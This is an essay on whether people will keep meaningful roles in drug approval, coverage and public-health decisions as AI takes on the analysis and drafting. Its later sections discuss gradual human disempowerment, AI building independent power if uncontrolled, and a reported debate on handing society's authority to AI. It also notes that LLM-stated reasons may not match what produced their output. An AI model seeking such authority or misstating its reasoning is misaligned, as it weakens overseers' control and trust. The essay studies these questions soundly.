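# Will humans keep meaningful decision-making roles in health regulation and health policy as AI does more of the work?

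## The decisions at stake and how people and AI can share them

Health regulation means making and enforcing binding rules for health products, care providers and those who pay for care. Regulators approve medicines, license hospitals and inspect factories. Health policy means choosing a health system's goals, priorities, spending and public measures, from which treatments a state insurer covers to whether schools close in an epidemic. Officials, expert committees and elected politicians have always done this work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the reading, analysis and drafting behind it, including at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. People still sign the decisions, but it is less clear whether they will continue to make them in practice, or whether they should.

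*Human Decision-making in an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Future in Health* (Doreswamy and Horstmanshof, 2022) is the plan for a research programme on this question. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof divide health care into clinical health services, which are the care of individual patients, and "complex health services", which are health regulation and health policy. They call the second domain complex because it involves so many public bodies, companies and opposing interests. A plainer name is non-clinical health services.

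A doctor treats a patient who can ask questions and refuse treatment, and the doctor often learns within days whether the treatment is working. A regulator decides for a population they will never meet. The harm from a bad decision may appear years later as a small rise in some statistic, and no single patient can show that the decision harmed them. A finding about doctors who use AI to read scans therefore applies only partly to regulators.

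When a company wants to sell a new drug, an agency decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks, for which patients and with what warnings. Much of that decision is factual, but no trial can settle how much risk of liver damage is worth a few more months of life. A public insurer then decides whether to pay for the drug. It may refuse even a safe and effective one because the same money might buy more health for other patients, who will usually never know that anyone weighed their interests. In a pandemic, governments have to decide within days, on thin evidence, whether to close schools or restrict travel, and much of the burden falls on people who are not ill. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof point to COVID-19, when rules, laws and public health measures interacted and varied from region to region. Evidence can settle much of the drug approval, less of the coverage decision and perhaps least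 of the school closure, which affects how much of each decision could sensibly be handed to a machine.

### A drug approval, step by step

The drug approval is the easiest of these to take apart. Details vary by country, but the work comes down to six steps:

1. Gather the evidence: the company's trial data, published studies, reports of side effects from places where the drug is already on sale.
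2. Analyse it: rerun the company's statistics, look for patterns in the side effects, check whether patients who dropped out could explain the result.
3. Draft an assessment of what the evidence shows and where it is weak.
4. Recommend approval, refusal, another trial, or approval for a narrower group of patients.
5. Decide. An official with legal authority signs.
6. Answer for the decision to the company, the courts, the legislature and the public, and reopen it if the drug turns out to be harmful.

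AI can take over steps 1 to 4, one at a time, while a person still signs at step 5. Once AI does the searching, the official no longer knows which studies it passed over. Once it does the analysis, it also determines which analyses are left out. Once it writes the draft, the official reads its account of which weaknesses matter. Once it makes the recommendation too, the official's job becomes finding a reason to reject a finished document. The agency's legal powers have not changed, and the signature looks the same.

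Officials already sign decisions that others have worked out. In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency makes the recommendation, and the European Commission takes the legal decision, normally following the advice and not redoing the science. But the committee's members are people whom the Commission can question, who can disagree with each other on the record, and who have reputations to lose. If AI does steps 1 to 4, the official at step 5 may be the only person in the chain. Step 6 then falls on that official alone, because a minister cannot dismiss software and a court cannot put it under oath, even if it can produce an explanation of the decision.

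### What the AI can do

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on an LLM, that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. Given a drug application, an agent might search a database of studies, download the trial data, run the statistics and write up the result. LLMs also produce fabrications, commonly called hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, such as a study that does not exist. A fabricated study in a drug assessment looks like any other reference, so someone has to try to find the study to discover that it is not real.

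The length of task that such systems can manage is growing fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the plot with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

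That pace does not translate directly to drug approval, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and a 50% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks. The same update found weaker results on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success rates in daily work are still modest but rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents at 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Gathering and analysing evidence for a drug approval is likely to move to AI sooner than recommending and deciding, because more parts of that work have answers that can be checked.

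### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about human oversight sort arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. The same drug application can be handled under any of these arrangements.

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. After the AI does steps 1 to 4, the drug stays off the market until the director approves it, even if the director is away. Some definitions require less. The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* describes a capability for human intervention in every decision, which a system could offer without waiting for approval.

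With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The approval goes out on Friday unless the director stops it, so a director who is busy, ill or inattentive has in effect said yes. With a human out of the loop, the system issues the approval with no one watching, and people find out afterwards.

Human in command means that people decide whether, where and under what rules the system is used, regardless of who or what handles individual cases. This is compatible with any of the other arrangements. The head of the agency might keep AI out of decisions about cancer drugs altogether, put a human in the loop for other new medicines, and let the system renew routine licences with a human on the loop. A parliament can be in command of a system that approves drugs without human involvement, provided that it chose this knowingly and can undo it.

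Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the arrangement to the risk. They would keep a human in the loop where the risk is high or medium, as when a researcher reviews the choices of a system that screens volunteers for a clinical trial. For low risks they accept a human on the loop, as with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes a case to a person when it cannot code the report or when there is doubt about how serious the effect was. This seems sensible, though it relies heavily on the software to detect doubtful cases. If the software classifies a serious case as minor without flagging any doubt, no person reviews it. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial. This is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop, which shows that even specialists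 use these terms loosely.

The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify who is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, compare two systems. One recommends videos, and people correct it when it shows something unsuitable. The other assists a doctor who has prescribed steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. It suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, and she either changes the prescription or explains that the pain comes first. In both systems a person and a machine exchange information, but the AI makes the decisions in the first and the doctor makes them in the second. Natarajan and colleagues call the doctor's arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" and point out that her practice would exist without the AI.

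A rough way to apply that observation to a drug agency is to imagine switching off its AI for a month. If the reviewers could carry on, only more slowly, they were making the decisions with the AI's help. If nobody at the agency could assess an application, it had a human in the loop in the sense of the video system, whatever its procedures call the arrangement. Natarajan and colleagues add that the two kinds of system can be nested, since automation suits well-defined subtasks. They consider finding drug interactions suitable for automation, but not general diagnosis. An agency could automate the interaction check and leave the approval to people.

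### What "meaningful" adds

These arrangements describe a person's place in the decision process, but not whether the person does anything there. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners wanted to rule out an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on. Hardly anyone could say what the principle required, though nearly everyone agreed with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and much of the later literature builds on it.

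The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who acts under a phobia fails the first requirement, because good reasons to act otherwise would not have moved him, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this account, extend it to processes that run partly through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

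The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. "Respond" is defined using an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact only if it would have given a different answer had the fact been different, so being right is not enough. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone noticed that it was tracking the snow in the wolf photographs. A drug agency's model could fail in the same way. If it were trained on past approvals, it might learn that applications from large, experienced companies usually succeed, and do well for years by tracking how polished the paperwork was. To meet the tracking condition, its recommendation would have to change if the drug were more toxic. It would also have to change if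 the legislature decided that patients with a fatal disease may accept more risk, because the relevant human reasons would have changed.

Under the tracing condition, for any outcome, at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this test, in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same could happen at a health agency if the software supplier knows how often its model misses a side effect but assumes the agency's director is responsible, while the director signs off without having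 seen that figure.

This account is permissive. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of legislators or designers, and the person to whom its actions are traced need not be involved in the individual case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly allow that a highly autonomous system can be under meaningful human control, and that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. So a well-built system that approved drugs by itself, under rules that a parliament had set and a named official understood, might be under meaningful human control even though no human had a meaningful role in deciding about any particular drug. Keeping decision-making roles for people therefore requires more than control in this sense.

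Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, conclude that there is no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. They searched five databases and an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines, with a cut-off in September 2021, and found 42 records that used the term in connection with health. Of these, 28 gave the concept one or two paragraphs, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. They coded the 168 passages that mentioned the term for matters such as who exercises the control, when, and for what purpose. In every category, they used the code "unspecified" between 103 and 161 times. They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which the label itself comes to justify a system that nobody has shown to be ethically acceptable.

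The literature was even weaker on regulation and policy, with little about what control means when the authority itself uses the AI. Clinicians were by far the most frequent answer to who is in control, with 25 mentions, and the examples include surgical robots, triage and diagnosis. Legislators and executive authorities appear as bodies that make control possible or check that it exists. The search is now five years old, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, from October 2025, still describes meaningful human control as relatively vague and contested in the legal domain.

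### Four tests for a meaningful role

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more usable starting point in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which covers oversight of AI in general. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and ask when a person who oversees an AI system can reliably reduce its risks. They name four conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (the will to do the job). They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

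Adapting this from overseeing a system to deciding a case, and adding the tracing condition, gives four tests of whether a decision-making role is meaningful.

Understanding comes first because the rest depend on it. The official must know the case and enough about the AI to see where it might be wrong. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, and agency directors have never rerun all the statistics themselves. A fair check is whether the director can name a finding that would have reversed the recommendation.

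A reviewer's freedom to disagree with the AI depends on working conditions as much as on character. Sterz and colleagues mention a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and an agency has similar problems. Reviewers will not disagree often if they have thirty files to clear by evening, or if they must write a justification for every departure from the AI's recommendation but not for following it.

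A reviewer has the power to change the outcome only if their refusal actually stops the drug. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which the human's actions have no effect by default. A reviewer's veto is also a pseudo-option if an appeals unit routinely restores the AI's recommendation whenever the reviewer rejects it.

Answerability means that this person has to explain the decision to others and faces consequences if it was careless. On its own, answerability can do harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning about the "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for an opaque system's failures, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Officials who could neither understand nor change the decisions they answer for are there to be blamed, and that role is hardly worth defending.

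The list no longer includes fitting intentions, because they depend on the person who fills the role and an agency can only encourage them. They still matter in regulation, where a reviewer may be hoping for a job in the industry. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that builds on the four conditions, similarly concludes that designers may be unable to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

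A rule that puts a human in the loop gives the official formal power and usually some accountability, but it does nothing to ensure that the official understands the decision or is free to disagree. Some decisions made without AI would also do badly on these tests. For example, a minister who signs many regulations at once may understand few of them. A fair assessment of an official's role with AI therefore compares it with the same official's role before AI.

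### Will people keep these roles, and should they?

People often confuse the question of whether humans will keep meaningful roles with the question of whether they should. The first asks for a prediction, which depends on laws, budgets, staffing, habit and what AI can do. The second is a question of value, though the answer also depends on facts about how well people and machines decide, separately and together.

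Whether humans keep meaningful decision-making roles may not depend on whether their involvement improves decisions. An agency that has lost a third of its reviewers may let AI make recommendations on every file to clear the backlog, even if those recommendations are worse. A statute may require a human signature for decades after it has stopped improving anything. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof ask whether humans *will* continue in meaningful roles, and propose to look for uniquely human attributes that influence decisions for the better. Finding one would give agencies a reason to keep people in these roles, but agencies do not always act on good reasons, especially when doing so costs money.

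## The arguments for and against keeping humans in charge

Many of the arguments for keeping people in charge would hold even if an AI made fewer mistakes than any committee. Someone has to answer for a decision, citizens need reasons they can contest, and evidence alone cannot settle what a health system should value. Two other arguments are partly claims about performance, so progress in AI could weaken them. One is that people cope better with unprecedented events, and the other is that people must keep practising in case the AI fails.

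### Accountability

The argument from accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a public authority harms someone, a person must be able to explain the decision and face consequences if it was careless.
2. Software cannot face consequences.
3. If software made the decision, no person did. The programmers never foresaw the case and the officials never looked at it.
4. So a person has to make the decision.

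Philosophers call the situation in premise 3 a responsibility gap. Timcke (2025) considers knowing who is responsible for a decision a tenet of democracy. He thinks AI agents put this at risk because even their developers often struggle to follow how the agents reach a result.

Premise 3 is easy to attack, since somebody bought the system, gave it a goal and switched it on. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks at how engineers build such systems and finds the line between human and machine decisions less clear than it seems. People take part in both, so he thinks a demand for a human decision is about when they take part. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions by staff they have never met. If they can answer for software in the same way, accountability requires a human in command but doesn't require anyone to read each file.

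A minister can answer for the policy of using an automated system more easily than for a single decision the system makes. Suppose the system refuses a drug for a rare childhood disease and the parents ask why. The minister can explain why the government adopted the system and how often it makes mistakes, but not why it refused this drug. If human staff had refused it, the minister could ask the person who wrote the assessment. How much this difference matters depends on whether an investigator can reconstruct the system's reasons afterwards. In one respect that may be easier than with people, because an investigator can rerun software with a single fact changed but cannot do the same with a committee.

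Requiring a person to sign off on an automated decision doesn't ensure that they review it well. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human's review. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can make accountability worse. If people supervise algorithms poorly, requiring supervision gives the public false reassurance and lets the agency and its supplier blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

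### Legitimacy

A government can be accountable for a decision even if it had no right to make it the way it did. Political philosophers call the right to exercise power legitimacy, and they disagree about whether it depends on outcomes, procedure or both. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks it depends on both. Judging by outcomes alone would justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it made verdicts more accurate, and judging by procedure alone would justify a respectful process that reliably led to bad outcomes.

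By "algocracy" Danaher means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen. A drug agency moves towards it whenever software chooses which studies its reviewers see. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
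2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Experts may well reach better outcomes, but Estlund holds that they have no right to rule unless they can justify their decisions in terms that other people can follow. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail this requirement. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency and may approve of it, but they can't find anything without the software.

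One objection to premise 2 is that engineers could build systems that people understand. Danaher accepts this in principle but gives three reasons why it is hard: suppliers and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers can't always interpret, and new algorithms are built on top of older ones. Secrecy is a particular problem for a drug agency. If it publishes its model, companies can tailor their applications to it, and if it doesn't, patients can't contest what the model does.

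Danaher argues that treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine the factors that drive a decision that binds them. On this view, they don't need every technical detail, but a general description such as "the system estimates whether benefits exceed risks" isn't enough.

A more awkward objection is that human institutions fail the same test. Crooked Timber (2026) discusses "Humphreys opacity", a term for processes too complex for any one person to follow, named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. States build bureaucracies partly to manage this opacity, but these bureaucracies add to it. Few patients could follow the statistics in a drug assessment written by people, and hardly any take part in one. Much of present regulation would fail the standard in Danaher's first premise, read strictly, so the fair question is whether AI makes these problems worse.

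Danaher's concern about opaque systems may not always apply. He was writing about data-mining systems, many of which could give no reasons. An LLM will write out its reasons in plain language when asked. But those reasons may not describe what actually produced its output, so a citizen who contests a recommendation may be disputing the wrong reasons.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision because he finds that none of four possible grounds supports it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, defects in the way machines reason, and wider effects on social power. He argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that performs well and respects due process, privacy and equality.

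Even a right of appeal to a human can do harm, according to an article in Psyche. It describes a hypothetical automated grading system in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that were correct. Human reviewers wrongly raise some of them, so the total number of errors goes up. Appeals against a drug regulator would probably be one-sided too, because a company can appeal against a refusal, but patients whom an approval will harm don't yet know who they are.

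Huq's conclusion applies to only part of health policy. He is concerned with decisions about individuals, such as welfare claims and bail, which governments make in large numbers and for which they have good records. He also says that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. Within these limits, machines might be allowed to renew pharmacy licences. His conclusion applies poorly to approving the first drug of its kind, and hardly at all to setting a coverage rule or closing schools.

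### What people accept

Surveys can show whether people object when a machine exercises power, but not whether that power is justified. The health experiments are mostly about patient care.

For *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues gave 3,030 people in Germany descriptions of hospital AI that varied in reliability, transparency, cost and autonomy. Average attitudes were between 4.2 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, which Kühne and colleagues describe as neutral to slightly negative. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, transparency up to 4% and autonomy up to 1.3%. People preferred AI that worked with staff to AI that worked alone, but this mattered much less than whether it was reliable. They strongly disapproved of systems whose results nobody could trace. These results support Danaher's requirement of comprehension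 more than his requirement of participation.

A Danish experiment that Kühne and colleagues describe, with about 1,000 participants, seems to contradict this. Participants cared most about whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning, and next about whether the system could be explained. People may not much mind how much of the work a machine does as long as a person is accountable for it, but this is a guess, because the two experiments used different questions and samples.

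Studies of what people want from health AI usually find that performance matters most. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical AI services. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 situations compared.

None of those 27 studies covered a regulator or a public health measure, so they are weak evidence about health policy. A patient who chooses the most accurate diagnosis for herself might still object to an AI closing her child's school, however accurate its forecast of infections.

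People can also judge algorithms unfairly. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) use "algorithm aversion" to mean a preference for human forecasters or decision makers even though algorithms generally do better. Attitudes also change, and Cary Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people who now want human decisions may in time call for decisions by AI. If legitimacy depended only on what people accept, the argument for human authority could stop holding once their attitudes changed.

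### Value choices

Coverage decisions illustrate the argument from value most clearly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years at half that quality.

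Suppose a new drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the current treatment and provides 1.5 extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or £20,000 per QALY. An AI could do much of the work behind that figure, such as estimating how long patients survive. But it can't determine from the trial data whether a QALY is worth paying £20,000 for. That depends on what the NHS would otherwise buy with the money and how much people care about the patients who would lose out.

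NICE had no explicit threshold when the government set it up in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected what its committees had been accepting. The UK government's impact assessment calls the range a "pragmatic compromise between affordability and access".

Ministers made the latest change to NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold. In December 2025 the health department confirmed a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, which the government had announced as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmacist's *Ministers to be granted power to set NICE cost thresholds*. Ministers then amended the regulations to give themselves the power to direct NICE on its threshold, and NICE put the new range into effect in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). It was the first rise in 20 years. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* reports that NICE expects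 to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result.

A drug that adds 1.5 QALYs for an extra £48,000 costs £32,000 per QALY gained. That figure was above the old range and is within the new one, though neither the drug nor the evidence has changed.

The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) justifies the new power by describing NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold as a matter of public policy for the elected government, because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. NICE keeps control of its other methods. An agency could divide work between people and AI in the same way, with politicians setting the threshold and AI doing the calculations.

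One objection is that an AI could learn the price from past decisions. NICE did something similar in 2004, and a model trained on its committees' records might well have arrived at the same range. But records of what the committees were willing to pay don't show what they should have paid. They would also have been little help in predicting a change that resulted from a trade deal.

The trade deal supports a different objection, that people make value choices badly. Of the 203 responses to the government's consultation, 76% opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a ministerial direction. Many respondents feared political interference, but 89% of the businesses that responded wanted the new power to cover all NICE guidance on health spending. The government went ahead, though it limited the power to two of NICE's programmes. Anyone who defends human authority over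 values has to defend it in cases like this, where the public had little influence and commercial interests may have had a lot. The best reply is that voters can remove a government, and a later one can change the threshold again.

Separating value judgments from calculations is also harder than it looks. NICE (2025) is replacing the 1990s data it uses to weight quality of life, and is asking 1,200 members of the public to judge different health states. It can apply a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to treatments for ultra-rare diseases, and also makes allowances for cures and health inequalities.

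Analysts usually count future health for less than present health, and the discount rate they use can greatly change a treatment's estimated cost per QALY. Take a treatment that costs £20,000 and gives one extra QALY in 20 years' time. At a rate of 3.5% a year, that QALY counts as about 0.50 today, so the treatment costs about £40,000 per QALY and falls outside the new range. At 1.5%, it counts as about 0.74, and the cost is about £27,000 per QALY, which is within the range. An official who asks an AI for "the cost per QALY" without fixing the rate leaves the AI to decide how much future health counts. To keep control of such value judgments, people need enough technical knowledge to see where the calculation depends on them.

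### Unprecedented events

The fourth argument is that people should make the most important decisions in health policy. A machine learning system predicts well when new cases resemble the past cases it learned from, but these decisions are sometimes about events without close precedent, such as a new virus.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but much worse in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning is of little use. If a tool can fail this way on a common illness, its developer's tests are weak evidence of how it would do in a new epidemic.

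Neither people nor AI systems have past data about a new virus. In early 2020 many experts reasoned from influenza, as a machine might have done. The two should therefore be compared on how they reason with little evidence. LLMs can work from biology and from reports published the same morning, as well as from past cases.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their findings are weak support for a permanent human role.

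A more durable form of the argument is about trust. Even if an AI became better than people at judging unprecedented events, a government would struggle to find out, because such events are rare and nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy. The government could test the AI on thousands of old licence renewals, but there have been too few pandemics for a similar test. This difficulty is also a reason to doubt human experts.

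### Loss of skill

To overrule an AI, officials need to be able to do the work themselves. People learn to assess drugs by doing it, often starting as juniors with the searching and drafting that AI takes over first. Once AI does that work, today's senior reviewers may still be able to spot a bad assessment, but their successors may not.

Human skill in regulatory review could disappear before AI is ready to replace it. When people expect machines to take over a task, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and young people have less reason to learn it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The resulting shortage becomes a reason to automate. A graduate who hears that AI will soon assess drug trials might sensibly choose another career, and the agency that can't fill the post might buy more software. This argument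 is an inference from incentives. Testing it would require measuring reviewers' abilities before and after an agency automates their work.

People have given up many skills, such as long division, without much harm. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people with calculators still had to understand when and how to use the arithmetic, whereas AI can increasingly handle that part as well. An agency could preserve its staff's ability to assess applications by giving them a random share to assess without AI. This would also let the agency keep comparing its staff with the software. But it would cost money every year, and it would look wasteful whenever the AI was right.

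### The case for machine authority

In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people decide where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often. Huq mentions the case among examples of public anxiety about machine decisions. It is also a good example for the case against keeping humans in charge, because whether a pipe is defective is a matter of fact, so the two methods can be compared directly.

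Delays in approving drugs also cause deaths. Suppose 2,000 patients a year need a drug that would give each of them 1.5 extra QALYs, and that those who miss it can't benefit later. If the agency takes six months longer to approve it, 1,000 patients miss out and lose 1,500 QALYs in total. Nobody will name these patients at an inquiry, so officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. A faster review is only a benefit if it catches as many harmful drugs as a slower one, and it shortens only part of the wait, since clinical trials take years.

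Another argument for AI is consistency, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the reasons governments will want to use it. Two human reviewers may reach different conclusions on similar files, and one reviewer may be stricter on some days than on others. But consistency is only an advantage if the system is right. Different reviewers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a flaw in a single model affects every file it reviews.

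Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automated decisions could protect minorities by reducing the influence of officials' unconscious prejudices. Zarsky also suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a majority that benefits from human bias. Danaher doesn't fully endorse the argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers might filter some of them out.

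Industry influence is the form of bias that matters most in drug regulation. The hope of a job in the industry can sway a human reviewer but not software. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems would not take bribes or build up independent power if their owners can control them. But a drug company can still study what kind of application the model favours and lobby whoever chooses the model. If one model reviews every application, learning to game it would be very profitable.

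In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning within existing administrative and constitutional law if they did so responsibly. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese takes up Huq's suggestion that citizens should demand better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This is a sensible test for finding water pipes, but for a coverage rule someone first has to decide what counts as better, which is a question of values.

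Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the inference that machines should decide because humans are flawed. Automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which in their view changes the decision itself. For example, a drug assessment might count months of survival but ignore how a treatment affects the patient's family, because the trial recorded only survival. An agency could then get faster and more consistent answers, but to a narrower question. Solove and Matsumi add that people often review an algorithm's output poorly, so adding a human reviewer may not restore what the algorithm left out.

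Supporters of machine authority can argue that if officials accept nearly every recommendation, the AI is in practice making the decisions, and an official's signature misleads the public. They can say it would be more honest to admit that the machine decides, test it thoroughly and publish its error rate. Green sees the same problem but would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

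### Whether anyone will choose

Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to decline even if nobody weighs these arguments and makes a decision. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. A government that relies on people has to treat them tolerably well. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and voters are left with formal powers that may no longer achieve much.

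Health agencies depend on their staff to notice problems and keep objecting to them. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide despite pressure from the company, and the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. No statute had told her to refuse it. At the time, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, and she restarted the 60 days each time by finding the application incomplete.

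Human decision-making could decline through a series of reasonable steps. One country's regulator uses AI to draft assessments and halves its review time. Companies begin to apply there first. In another country, patient groups ask why they are waiting, and a minister tells the regulator to catch up. It adopts the same tools, then leaves some posts empty when reviewers retire. After ten years officials still sign the decisions, but they depend on AI to tell them what the evidence shows, and perhaps on another AI to check the first. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar for legislators, who would formally make the decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

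Some of this pressure already exists. In the UK government's consultation, respondents who wanted ministers to have wider powers over NICE argued that this could make Britain a more attractive market. But a slow regulator does not go bankrupt as a slow company does. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure on states to rivalry between countries, lower administrative costs and the appeal of officials who never disobey. These incentives are real but probably work more slowly than a market and leave people more time to object.

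Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the theory leaves out people's objections. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding towards disaster and hardly anyone resisting. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology means as well as to its effects, and their conflicts can slow or reverse a trend. Flint is a small example, since the residents got their way even though the tool worked. Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden upheaval.

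Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that better AI will transform society by itself. They expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), likewise see no prospect of a "post-human bureaucracy", and expect the results to depend on how imperfect technology collides with complicated human institutions.

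This is a good reason to expect human roles to last longer than AI's abilities alone would suggest, but it doesn't show that they will last indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and they want to know whether drug testing could be faster and how to rethink regulatory institutions. A reformed agency might well employ fewer reviewers. Legislators would at least have chosen that knowing what they were giving up, and they could reverse it if the agency still had people able to do the work.

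In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about the broader question of whether humans should hand control of society to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will and should hand authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed the portrayal. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, opposed a "handover" of society. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control was "a terrible sales pitch". It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

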